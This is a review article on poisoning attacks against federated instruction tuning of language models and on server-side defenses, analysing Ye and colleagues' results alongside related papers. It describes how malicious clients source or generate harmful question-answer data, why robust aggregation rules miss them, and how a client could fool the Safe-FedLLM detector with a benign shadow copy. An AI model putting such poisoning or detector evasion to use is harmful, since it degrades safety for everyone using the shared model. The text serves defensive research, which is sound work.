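# Poisoning attacks and server-side defense in federated instruction tuning of language models

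## How can one participant's data make a jointly trained model unsafe?

Federated instruction tuning lets several parties train one language model together while each keeps its own data private. Because the data is private, nobody else can check what a participant trains on. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (ICLR 2025) showed that a minority of participants can exploit this by training on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. This makes the shared model far less safe than it would have been with honest training, and the standard statistical filters do little to stop it. Ye and colleagues also proposed repairing the model with a short extra round of safety training, which the coordinating party runs after the joint training ends.

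### Instruction tuning, federated learning and LoRA

Developers usually build a chat model in three stages (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *OpenFedLLM*). Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model general knowledge. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of an instruction and a response, so that it answers requests instead of continuing the text. Value alignment, the last stage, uses human or AI judgments of which of two answers is better. The model can learn safe behavior during instruction tuning as well as value alignment, since some of the instruction-response pairs may show a harmful request followed by a refusal.

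During instruction tuning the model learns to predict the response. For an instruction x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on (a token is a word or a piece of one), training lowers the loss

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the trainable weights. The loss falls as the recorded response becomes more probable. No term in it depends on whether anyone ought to give that response, so a model can fit instructions for a bomb exactly as it fits a recipe for soup.

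McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to collect. Each participant, called a client, trains the current model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a central server, which combines the updates. With language models, the clients are more likely to be organizations that have their own data and hardware. They have an incentive to join because the joint model can be more accurate than one trained only on their own data. In one *OpenFedLLM* experiment, 50 clients held 10,000 examples of financial sentiment analysis between them. The jointly trained model averaged 83.2% accuracy on three tests, compared with 72.2% for a model trained on one client's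 data alone.

Sending billions of weights back and forth every round would be slow, so federated instruction tuning commonly uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, giving W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is a small number that limits how complex the correction can be. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 32, the two thin matrices hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. In the *OpenFedLLM* framework, clients train and send under 1% as many weights as the base model contains. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, includes a ready-made example that tunes a Mistral model this way on programming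 data.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each has the same four steps.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current shared model, θ(t).
2. Each of these clients trains the model for a few steps on its own data and obtains a local version, θₖ(t).
3. The clients send their local versions to the server. With LoRA, they send only the thin matrices.
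4. The server averages them into the next shared model: θ(t+1) = Σₖ pₖ θₖ(t).

The weight pₖ is client k's share of the data held by all clients taking part in that round, Nₖ / Σᵢ Nᵢ. McMahan and colleagues named this rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg.

If the server samples three clients with 500 examples each, one of them malicious, every pₖ is 500/1,500 and the new model is the equally weighted average of the three local versions. All three clients started from the same θ(t), so the shared model moves by the average of their changes, which includes one third of the malicious client's change. (The server averages the A and B matrices separately, so the one-third share is only approximate for the product BA.) In the next round, every client, honest or not, starts from the altered model.

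### What the malicious client does

Ye and colleagues sort training pairs into three kinds. Normal data are ordinary questions with helpful answers. Aligned data are harmful questions with safe answers, typically refusals. Unaligned data are harmful questions with harmful answers. An honest client trains on normal data, aligned data or both, while a malicious client trains on unaligned data.

Under these definitions, the attacker has more influence on the model's safety than its one-third share suggests. Suppose that 50 of each honest client's 500 examples are aligned and the other 450 are normal. The round then contains 100 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests and 500 that teach it to comply. The honest clients have two thirds of the weight, but most of their examples have nothing to do with safety. The figure of 50 is hypothetical, and Ye and colleagues don't report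 how many refusals their honest datasets contain. But some imbalance of this sort seems likely wherever honest clients' data come from everyday conversations.

The threat model assumes an attacker with modest capabilities. Each attacker is one client that wants the model to give harmful answers to harmful requests but answer ordinary requests normally, so that ordinary users notice nothing wrong. It can train its local model on any data it likes, and it can either find unaligned data in public sources or generate some with an off-the-shelf language model. It doesn't need to see other clients' data or updates. It follows the protocol, receiving the model, running ordinary instruction tuning and sending back the result, and differs from an honest client only in its training data. Because it doesn't edit its weights by hand, this attack is distinct from model poisoning.

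Those data are easy to get. One source is the public datasets that researchers release to make models safer. In BeaverTails, human annotators have marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, and an attacker can keep the unsafe ones. HH-RLHF, a preference dataset, pairs each instruction with a preferred and a less preferred response, and the attacker keeps the less preferred one. Because public datasets are finite, Ye and colleagues also generated data automatically. They had an off-the-shelf model write harmful requests in batches and then answer each one with no regard for safety. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced the set they call MaliciousGen. Two other models worked about as well.

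Older poisoning attacks on federated learning mostly targeted classifiers, and the standard technique was label flipping, in which a malicious client might label its cat photos as dogs. Honest clients train the same weights to label similar photos as cats, so the malicious update points against theirs, which the server can look for. Unaligned data don't conflict with normal data in this way. An honest client's examples might explain in detail how to make a sandwich and a malicious client's how to make a bomb, but both train the model to answer fully and directly. The malicious text is also fluent and may even be factually correct. *OpenFedLLM*, which shares several authors with the later work on the attack, described this possibility as an open problem in February 2024.

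This argument compares unaligned data only with normal data, so it is weaker when honest clients also hold aligned data. Aligned data teaches the model to refuse the same kind of request that unaligned data teaches it to comply with. How visible this conflict is in the updates has to be tested empirically. *Safe-FedLLM*, by Tao, Tian and colleagues, reports that LoRA updates do show distinct behavior.

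### The experimental setup

Ye and colleagues built their experiments on the OpenFedLLM framework. Their main tests pair each of two honest datasets with each of two malicious ones and hold everything else fixed.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama2-7B, pre-trained only |
| Clients | 10, of which 3 malicious |
| Clients per round | 3, drawn at random |
| Data | 500 examples per client |
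| Length | 100 rounds, with 10 local steps of 16 examples each |
| LoRA rank | 32 |
| Honest data | LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, both logs of real conversations with chatbots |
| Malicious data | BeaverTails or MaliciousGen |

Because clients are sampled at random, the attacker's share of updates varies from round to round. With 3 malicious clients among 10 and 3 sampled per round, about 29% of rounds contain no malicious client and about 53% contain one. In the remaining 18% or so, malicious clients are the majority, which violates the assumption of any filtering rule that expects most updates to come from honest clients. Each client takes part in about 30 rounds and so goes through its 500 examples nearly ten times.

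The experiments start from a pre-trained Llama2-7B with no safety training, so any tendency to refuse in the final model comes mostly from the honest clients' conversations. The results therefore measure the extent to which poisoned data prevents a model from learning safe behavior. They do not measure how well the attack would undo a developer's existing safety training.

### How the experiments measure safety and helpfulness

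To measure safety, Ye and colleagues gave the final model the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, and scored its answers in three ways. AdvBench's 520 requests are quite repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), so how a model handles this one topic can change its score by almost five points.

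The Rule score is the percentage of answers that contain a stock phrase of refusal. It can err in either direction, and one error is to count an answer as unsafe because it lacks such a phrase, even if it would be useless to a criminal. When Souly and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), matching refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap for requests translated into rarely used languages. Keyword matching put the attack's success at 96.0% and a stricter evaluator put it at 2.7%, in part because one model often just translated the request back into English. This error is probably mild in the results of Ye and colleagues, who used no jailbreaks. Jailbreaks tend to garble answers, and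 on plain requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, the same two methods gave 30% and 24%.

The opposite error, in which Rule passes an unsafe answer, appears to be more common. A model can apologize or say that something is illegal, and then help anyway. In the WildChat experiment without an attacker, 79.04% of answers passed Rule but only 43.27% passed MD-Judge, so at least 35.77% contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe by MD-Judge. Ye and colleagues collected no human ratings to show which measure was right.

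MD-Judge is a language model that reads a request and its answer together and classifies the pair as safe or unsafe. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, fine-tuned it on ordinary question-and-answer pairs and on pairs altered by attacks. Because it reads the whole answer, its score is a better guide than a count of phrases. But classifiers of this type are sensitive to how an answer is written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers they missed by up to 0.24. This is a concern when comparing two models that write differently, as a model before and after extra training may well do. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports that model judges recognize explicit harm such as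 violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. AdvBench's requests for bombs are of the explicit kind, which is easier to judge.

The third safety measure, RM, is the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict how a person would rate an answer. Higher scores are better, but they are not percentages and have no natural zero, so they are useful only for comparing models on the same requests. RM has a weakness similar to MD-Judge's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites evidence that style and subtle presentation cues distort reward models' scores.

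Ye and colleagues measure helpfulness with a single score, MT-1. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), with ten questions in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In the usual procedure, as *GATEAU* (2024) describes it, GPT-4 grades each part from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues used only the first part because they trained on single exchanges. A difference of 0.1 in MT-1 amounts to eight grade points across the 80 questions, which a few lucky or unlucky answers could produce. Model judges have also tended to favor longer answers regardless of content. And because MT-Bench tests general ability, it gives little indication of whether a model has started to refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous.

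## How much damage does the attack do, and can the server tell who caused it?

When three of the ten clients are malicious, the shared model loses most of the safety it would otherwise have learned. The table shows Ye and colleagues' results for Llama2-7B when the server combined updates with plain FedAvg. Higher scores are better on both MD-Judge (safety) and MT-1 (helpfulness).

| Honest data | Malicious data | MD-Judge, no attack | MD-Judge, attacked | Drop in points | Relative drop | MT-1, no attack | MT-1, attacked |
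|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.15 | 25.96 | 40.2 | 61% | 4.19 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 66.15 | 11.35 | 54.8 | 83% | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.27 | 12.31 | 31.0 | 72% | 4.75 | 4.54 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 43.27 | 5.78 | 37.5 | 87% | 4.75 | 4.40 |

Even without an attacker, MD-Judge rated about a third of the models' answers unsafe when the honest data came from LMSYS-Chat, and well over half when it came from WildChat. The models already complied with harmful requests often, and after the attack they did so most of the time. With WildChat and MaliciousGen, only about 30 of the 520 answers were still safe.

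Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack can "reduce safety rate by 70%". This is a fair summary of the four settings as a relative figure, but a reader could easily take it for percentage points. The largest absolute drop in their main tables is 54.8 points, and the closest match to 70% is the relative drop of 72% with WildChat and BeaverTails.

The attacked model stays about as helpful as before, which is what the attacker wants. MT-1 hardly moved with LMSYS-Chat. It fell by 0.21 and 0.35 with WildChat, but this may be noise: in WildChat runs with no attacker, changing only the rule for combining updates moved MT-1 between 4.36 and 4.75. In another test, each honest client held 250 LMSYS-Chat conversations and 250 programming examples. The attack cut MD-Judge from 42.12 to 7.50, while the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, slipped from 17.1% to 14.6%. (The unattacked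 score of 42.12 is itself well below the 66.15 for conversations alone, presumably because the honest data contained fewer refusals.)

### Fewer attackers, larger groups and other models

One malicious client in ten is enough to do serious damage. With WildChat and BeaverTails, it lowered the Rule score, which counts refusal phrases, from 79.04 to 54.81. This was 60% of the drop caused by three malicious clients, yet the single attacker took part in about 30 of the 100 rounds. A second attacker brought Rule down to 36.15, and a third and fourth made little further difference (38.65 and 34.04). Ye and colleagues report only Rule for this comparison. Since two attackers appear to do slightly more harm than three, single runs probably vary by at least a few points.

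The damage is similar with more clients. When 30% of clients were malicious, the MD-Judge score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 with 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 100. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Ye and colleagues listed relying on Llama2 as a limitation. They later added Mistral-7B, whose Rule score fell from 89.81 to 45.77 with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, compared with a fall from 82.88 to 49.81 for Llama2 in the same setting.

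Tao and colleagues reproduced the attack on two newer models, using the same datasets. On Llama3.1-8B, with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the MD-Judge score fell from 75.77 to 14.81. The Qwen2.5-7B results are more informative because that model scored between 95.00 and 96.73 without an attacker. With three malicious clients in ten, it scored between 26.35 and 44.23. The largest drop was 69.4 points, so the attack can indeed lower a model's score by about 70 points, although Ye and colleagues' main tables show no drop that large.

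Llama2-7B had no safety training. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether malicious clients can also undo a developer's existing safety training. It started from four chat models with such training and used an AI judge to measure the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. This rate was below 4% before the joint training. With malicious clients among the 15 participants, it passed 70% by round 20 in most of the LoRA runs.

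The damage also persisted after the attackers left. In one test, the success rate on AdvBench had reached as much as 57% by the time three malicious clients dropped out after round 5. Several more rounds of honest training on medical questions did not noticeably lower it. Li and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times that of Ye and colleagues, which may have sped up the damage.

### Six rules for combining updates

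If some clients may be malicious, the server can replace FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule, which is designed to exclude or outweigh suspicious updates. Ye and colleagues tested six such rules.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two rules that work on one weight at a time. Median takes the middle client value. Trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end, highest and lowest, and averages the rest.

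Krum compares whole updates. For n updates V₁ … Vₙ, of which up to f may be malicious, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, give update i the score

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. The server keeps the update with the lowest score, which is the one with the closest neighbors.

DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes a preset number of clients that lie furthest out along it. Residual fits a line to the clients' values for each weight and gives less influence to clients far from the line.

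Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed FoolsGold, described in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, to defend against an attacker who controls several accounts. They reasoned that these accounts share a goal and so send similar updates, while honest clients have different data and send more varied ones. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates repeatedly point in the same direction. This reasoning fits the main experiments badly, because all the honest clients drew their data from a single dataset and their updates could be expected to be similar too.

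None of the six restored much safety, as the MD-Judge scores show.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 66.15 | 43.27 | 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 11.35 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Median | 23.85 | 13.65 | 10.58 | 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 9.62 | 14.04 | 5.96 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 16.73 | 9.42 | 7.89 |
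| DnC | 25.38 | 12.12 | 7.12 | 9.04 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 12.12 | 10.96 | 6.35 |
| Residual | 23.65 | 10.19 | 10.77 | 6.15 |

Ye and colleagues' tables show larger gains from existing defenses than the "at most 4%" they claim. Krum raises the MD-Judge score by 5.4 points with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen. DnC raises the Rule score by 15 points, from 30.58 to 45.58, with WildChat and MaliciousGen.

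These exceptions don't change the conclusion. Across the 24 combinations of rule and setting, the MD-Judge score rose by an average of only 0.1 points, and it fell in 11 of them. In the WildChat runs with no attacker, MD-Judge scores ranged from 40.00 to 46.15 depending on the rule, so a gain of five points could be chance. The model whose Rule score rose 15 points with DnC still scored only 9.04 on MD-Judge, so many of its extra refusal phrases must have come with harmful answers.

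### Three updates per round are very few to compare

Most of these rules rely on honest updates outnumbering malicious ones. But with three updates per round, malicious clients have the majority in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or the 18% of rounds mentioned earlier. When two of the three updates are malicious, the honest one may well be the outlier, and a rule that removes outliers would discard it.

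Krum needs more than a simple majority of honest clients. Blanchard and colleagues prove its guarantee only for n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of updates and f the number of attackers, so covering even one attacker requires at least five updates. With n = 3 and f = 1, the score sums over 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbors, so every update scores zero and the original tie-break picks the client with the smallest identifier. Ye and colleagues don't explain how their version handles this case. If all ten clients had taken part in every round, the condition would have held for three attackers.

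Trimmed mean has a similar problem. With three equally weighted clients, it can either drop the highest and lowest values, which leaves the median, or drop none, which leaves the ordinary average. It therefore gives the same result as either Median or FedAvg.

But small samples are probably not the whole explanation. A single malicious client in ten never has a majority, but Krum and DnC still scored lower on Rule in that test (47.69 and 47.88) than FedAvg (54.81). With two malicious clients, they scored 17 and 21 points higher than FedAvg. Tao and colleagues also drew three clients from ten. On Qwen2.5-7B, DnC raised the MD-Judge score by 23 to 34 points in all four settings, but left it about 30 points below the unattacked model's score. On Llama3.1-8B, DnC never raised it by more than 2.5 points. The base model evidently matters, although Tao and colleagues don't explain why.

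### Do malicious updates look different?

Ye and colleagues have a more general explanation for the failures, which is that unaligned and normal data change the model in similar ways.

To test this, they assigned two clients to each of five datasets, three honest (LMSYS-Chat, WildChat and Dromedary-verbose) and two malicious (BeaverTails and MaliciousGen). At round 100 they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which measures how closely their directions match. A heatmap of these similarities shows no separate cluster of malicious clients. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients, and none of the four rules they examined identified all the malicious clients.

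This is weak evidence for a general claim. It covers only the last round, when the learning rate is near its lowest and the model has already trained on both kinds of data many times. Four of the ten clients were malicious, so Krum's guarantee again does not apply, since 10 is not greater than 2 × 4 + 2. A single similarity figure for a whole update can also hide a consistent difference in a small part of it.

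Li and colleagues tested the aggregation rules under conditions that favored them more. All 15 clients took part in every round and only three were malicious, so honest clients always had a large majority. The 12 honest clients all held medical questions, all held mathematics problems, or were split so that six held each. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench for Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct after 20 rounds, where lower is safer. The rate started at 1.3%.

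| Rule | Medical only | Mathematics only | Six clients of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. ClippedClustering limits the size of each update, groups the updates by direction, and averages the largest group. In the medical setting, both DnC and ClippedClustering stopped the attack completely, so the server can sometimes tell malicious updates from honest ones.

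Both rules failed on the mixture, probably because the medical and mathematics clients differed from each other at least as much as from the attackers. If a clustering rule split off the six mathematics clients, the attackers' share of the remaining group would rise from a fifth to a third. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to such differences among honest clients, but this can't explain why DnC did much worse than plain averaging on mathematics alone.

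### A detector trained on known attacks

Tao and colleagues took a different approach in *Safe-FedLLM* and trained a classifier to recognize malicious updates. Before the joint training begins, they simulate honest and malicious clients and record how each one changes the LoRA B matrices in the model's first layer. They scale each set of changes to length 1, giving a vector x, and fit a logistic regression:

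s = σ(a·x + c)

The function σ turns the result into a probability that the update is malicious. The learned vector a gives the direction in which malicious updates differ from honest ones. During joint training, the server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. To handle rounds where attackers are the majority, it skips any round in which nearly all clients look malicious.

In the most effective version, each client also trains a "shadow" copy of the LoRA weights, which is used only for detection and never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags a fraction ρ of a client's local steps, the server multiplies that client's aggregation weight by (1 − ρ)⁷. A client with three of its ten steps flagged keeps about 8% of its normal weight.

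With 30% of clients malicious, this version caught every malicious update on Llama3.1-8B and flagged no honest ones. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, it raised the MD-Judge score from 14.81 to 77.12, slightly above the 75.77 measured without an attack. A variant of Krum, the best of the older rules in that setting, reached 20.58. On Qwen2.5-7B, the shadow version brought the score back to about 96 in every setting.

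This success is compatible with the failure of the older rules. Suppose an update has a million weights, honest updates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in each weight, and malicious updates are shifted by 10 in one particular direction. The squared distance between two honest updates then averages 2,000,000, and between an honest and a malicious one 2,000,100. Chance variation in these squared distances is around 2,800, so a rule that compares them is very unlikely to find the attacker. Along that one direction, however, the malicious update is 10 standard deviations from the honest average. Tao and colleagues could find the direction because they had labeled examples of the attack. Their plot of the two groups also relies on labels, because they drew it with a method that finds the view that best separates known groups.

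The classifier depends on labeled examples, which limits what the result proves. Its training examples came from the same datasets as the attacks, although Tao and colleagues kept the individual items separate. They don't report how well the classifier detects harmful data from a source it wasn't trained on.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge several practical limits. Clients must start from the same random LoRA weights that the server used to train the classifier, which may be hard to guarantee. A classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another. Updates also drift as the shared model changes, so detection based on the main weights becomes less precise in later rounds. In the two versions that use those weights, they freeze each client's trust score after round 20, so a client could behave well for 20 rounds and attack afterwards.

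The shadow version avoids the drift, but each client trains its own shadow copy, and the server can't check what data went into it. A dishonest client could train the shadow copy on harmless conversations and the real one on harmful answers. The attacker Ye and colleagues describe follows the protocol, but a real one might not. Judging clients by the final update that enters the average would prevent this, but the version that does so was weaker. It restored the MD-Judge score to only 65.96 on Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, and in the same setting on Qwen2.5-7B it reached 56.73, below DnC's 67.12.

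Detection without labeled attacks remains unproven for this kind of data. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) screens clients without labeled examples, using how they change the model's normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. But the paper tests this method on clients who train on wrong words, not fluent harmful answers, and it excludes attackers who deliberately imitate honest updates. Standard LoRA also freezes the normalization layers, so the server would have no such changes to examine.

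All of these methods judge each client as a whole, which helps little if harmful examples are scattered among honest clients who don't know they have them. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found existing defenses ineffective in that situation. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) concludes that untrusted data held by honest clients may be a more practical threat than a few malicious clients. Both papers study backdoors, which make the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, so they don't show how common scattered harmful answers are or how much damage they would do.

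## How does the server repair the model, and how well does it work?

Ye and colleagues propose what they call a post-hoc defense, in which the server lets the joint training finish and then trains the shared model, which may be damaged, further on examples of safe behavior. The server doesn't have to find the malicious clients. It also doesn't need an estimate of their number, which Krum and DnC require, or labeled malicious updates, which the Safe-FedLLM classifier requires. Because the server supplies the extra examples itself, it doesn't need access to the clients' data.

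The server starts from the LoRA weights that FedAvg produced in the last round and keeps the base model frozen. It then fine-tunes those weights on 1,000 examples of its own for 500 steps, minimizing the same loss that the clients used. If each step uses 16 examples, as in the joint training, the server uses each one eight times. This is a substantial amount of training, although Ye and colleagues call it "a few" steps. The joint training is a sequence of only 1,000 steps (100 rounds of 10), and its averaging dilutes each client's changes with those of two others, which doesn't happen in the repair. The repair still needs little compute, since Ye and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

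### How the server makes the data

The 1,000 examples include aligned data (harmful requests with safe answers) and normal data (ordinary questions with helpful answers). A language model can write both kinds in two steps.

1. **Write the requests.** One prompt asks the model for ten questions that a malicious user might ask to get dangerous information. Another asks for ten questions that a curious user might ask about everyday topics. The server repeats the prompts until it has enough questions.
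2. **Write the answers.** The server gives the ordinary questions to the model unchanged. To each harmful question it adds a reminder that the question is dangerous and a request for a safe response.

One harmful question is how to hack into someone's phone, and the recorded answer begins by explaining that this is illegal. The final training pair contains that question and answer but leaves out the reminder, so the shared model learns to answer safely without one. An example of an ordinary question is how to convert 200 dollars to euros.

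The aligned data train the model to refuse, and the normal data are meant to keep it helpful. If every example were a refusal, the model could fit the data by refusing everything. Ye and colleagues don't report the proportions of the two kinds or test a repair without normal data, so it is unclear how much the normal data contribute.

Ye and colleagues made MaliciousGen in almost the same way, but asked for direct answers instead of safe ones. They used the same generated harmful questions for attack and defense, so in the MaliciousGen experiments the server may have trained on safe answers to the questions the attackers used. A real server couldn't count on this overlap, but it probably doesn't explain the results. When Mistral-7B-Instruct, which generated MaliciousGen, also wrote the server's data, the repaired models scored higher on MD-Judge after attacks with BeaverTails than after attacks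 with MaliciousGen, even though the BeaverTails questions come from elsewhere.

### Three sources of data

Ye and colleagues compare three sources, which they call levels, for the server's examples. At Level 1, the server samples both kinds of data from an existing dataset. At Level 2, an outside model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, generates the examples. At Level 3, the attacked model generates them, so the server needs no outside help.

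Level 3 relies on a model that complies with most harmful requests to write the examples that should stop it from complying. This can work because very little of the task requires the model to behave safely on its own. A model willing to write about harmful things can still invent harmful questions, and the ordinary questions raise no safety issue. When the model answers the harmful questions, the reminder has already told it that they are dangerous. It only has to follow the instruction to answer safely, and the attack leaves its ability to follow instructions largely intact.

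The attacked model may also retain information about which requests are harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal activations of several models, including versions of Llama2 and Qwen2. At the last token of a request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied. At the last token of the full prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request, they clustered by whether the model refused. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also distinguishes harmfulness from refusal in its review of earlier research.

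If this holds for the models that Ye and colleagues attacked, the reminder could help by connecting surviving information about harm to a safe response. That is only an inference, and the models in the activation study had already learned to refuse, whereas Llama2-7B had no safety training before the joint training. Ye and colleagues also don't report what share of the attacked model's supposedly safe answers were in fact safe.

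### Safety after the repair

The table shows MD-Judge scores, where higher is safer.

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | Attacked | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.15 | 25.96 | 44.23 | 84.23 | 72.88 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 66.15 | 11.35 | 34.32 | 83.08 | 72.69 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.27 | 12.31 | 17.50 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
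| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 43.27 | 5.78 | 13.27 | 72.50 | 62.12 |

In all four settings, Levels 2 and 3 made the model safer than it would have been without an attack, while Level 1 never did.

The abstract slightly understates the results when it gives the largest gain as "at most 69% absolute improvement". This figure appears to refer to Level 2 with WildChat and BeaverTails, where the score rose by 69.81 points. Unlike the 70% figure for the attack, it is in percentage points. The gain was larger with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen (71.73 points) and in two of the additional tests below (72.70 and 80.38 points).

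The results are less favorable on the Rule score, which counts refusal phrases. After the Level 2 repair, it was between 77.12 and 82.12, and in three of the four settings it remained below the unattacked model's score. With LMSYS-Chat, the attacked models scored at least 23 points higher on Rule than on MD-Judge, because many answers contained a refusal phrase but were still harmful. After the repair, their MD-Judge scores were 5 to 7 points higher than their Rule scores, so MD-Judge must have rated some answers safe that contained none of the phrases Rule counts.

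The repair thus changed the model's writing style as well as which requests it carries out, and a change of style can cause errors in a safety classifier. The largest such effect that Eiras and colleagues found, 0.24, is too small to explain gains of 58 to 72 points, but it might account for much of the 17 or 18 points by which the repaired LMSYS-Chat models exceed the unattacked one.

### Why Level 1 does so little

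Ye and colleagues don't name the Level 1 dataset in either the June 2024 version of their paper or the final one, so it is hard to say why Level 1 is weak. On an unattacked WildChat model, Level 1 lowered MD-Judge slightly, from 43.27 to 41.35, and raised MT-1 from 4.75 to 4.89. On the two attacked WildChat models, it raised Rule by 19 and 20 points but MD-Judge by only 5 and 7. These models apparently learned to use more refusal phrases without becoming much safer.

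A dataset of ordinary conversations with few refusals, some of which go on to help anyway, could produce this pattern. It would resemble the data that honest clients already had. If the server used such a dataset, the result shows, unsurprisingly, that more of the same data can't repair the model. It doesn't show that generated data are generally better than existing safety data, such as the safe pairs in BeaverTails, which a server could also train on.

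Level 3 scored 10 to 24 points below Level 2. Part of this gap may exist because Mistral-7B-Instruct is a finished chat model and writes better examples. Without an attack, Level 3 reached 69.62 with WildChat, only 5 points below Level 2. After the attacks it reached 57.69 and 62.12, so the damage to the model seems to have lowered Level 3's score by roughly 8 to 12 points.

### The repair adds safety that the model never had

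In the WildChat test without an attacker, the Level 2 repair raised the model's MD-Judge score from 43.27 to 74.62. There was no damage to undo, so all of this gain came from teaching the model safe behavior that it hadn't learned from the honest clients. Part of the gain in the attacked models must also come from this teaching rather than from undoing the attack. For a base model like this one, the procedure is largely the safety training that a developer would normally do.

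The unattacked, unrepaired model is therefore an easy baseline to beat. Comparing repaired models with and without an attack is more informative. At Level 2 with WildChat, the unattacked model scored 74.62 after repair, the one attacked with BeaverTails 82.12, and the one attacked with MaliciousGen 72.50. An attack is unlikely to have made the model safer, so the differences probably reflect chance variation between runs. On this test, the attacks had no clear effect after the repair. This is stronger evidence for the method than the headline figure, although it comes from one honest dataset and apparently from single runs.

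### Other conditions

Ye and colleagues also tested the Level 2 repair with more clients, different numbers of attackers, another base model and a mixture of conversation and programming data.

| Test | Measure | No attack | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clients | MD-Judge | 55.96 | 11.35 | 80.77 |
| 100 clients | MD-Judge | 54.62 | 9.42 | 82.12 |
| Conversations and code | MD-Judge | 42.12 | 7.50 | 87.88 |
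| Mistral-7B | Rule | 89.81 | 45.77 | 89.04 |
| 10% malicious clients | Rule | 79.04 | 54.81 | 75.77 |
| 20% malicious clients | Rule | 79.04 | 36.15 | 74.23 |
| 30% malicious clients | Rule | 79.04 | 38.65 | 82.12 |
| 40% malicious clients | Rule | 79.04 | 34.04 | 77.69 |

The repaired model's score doesn't fall as the number of clients or the share of attackers rises. This makes sense because the server trains only the final model, so the number of clients affects the repair only by changing the model the server starts from. The results for Mistral-7B and for different shares of attackers are less certain because they rely on Rule. Mistral-7B is also a favorable case for Level 2, because the outside model that writes the data is a tuned version of it.

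The server can combine the repair with any of the robust aggregation rules, but there seems to be little reason to. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the seven models (one trained with FedAvg and six with the robust rules) scored between 23.65 and 27.88 on MD-Judge before the repair and between 82.31 and 88.08 after it. The average gain was 59.75 points, slightly more than the 57.25 that Ye and colleagues state in the text. The model trained with Krum scored highest before the repair and lowest after it.

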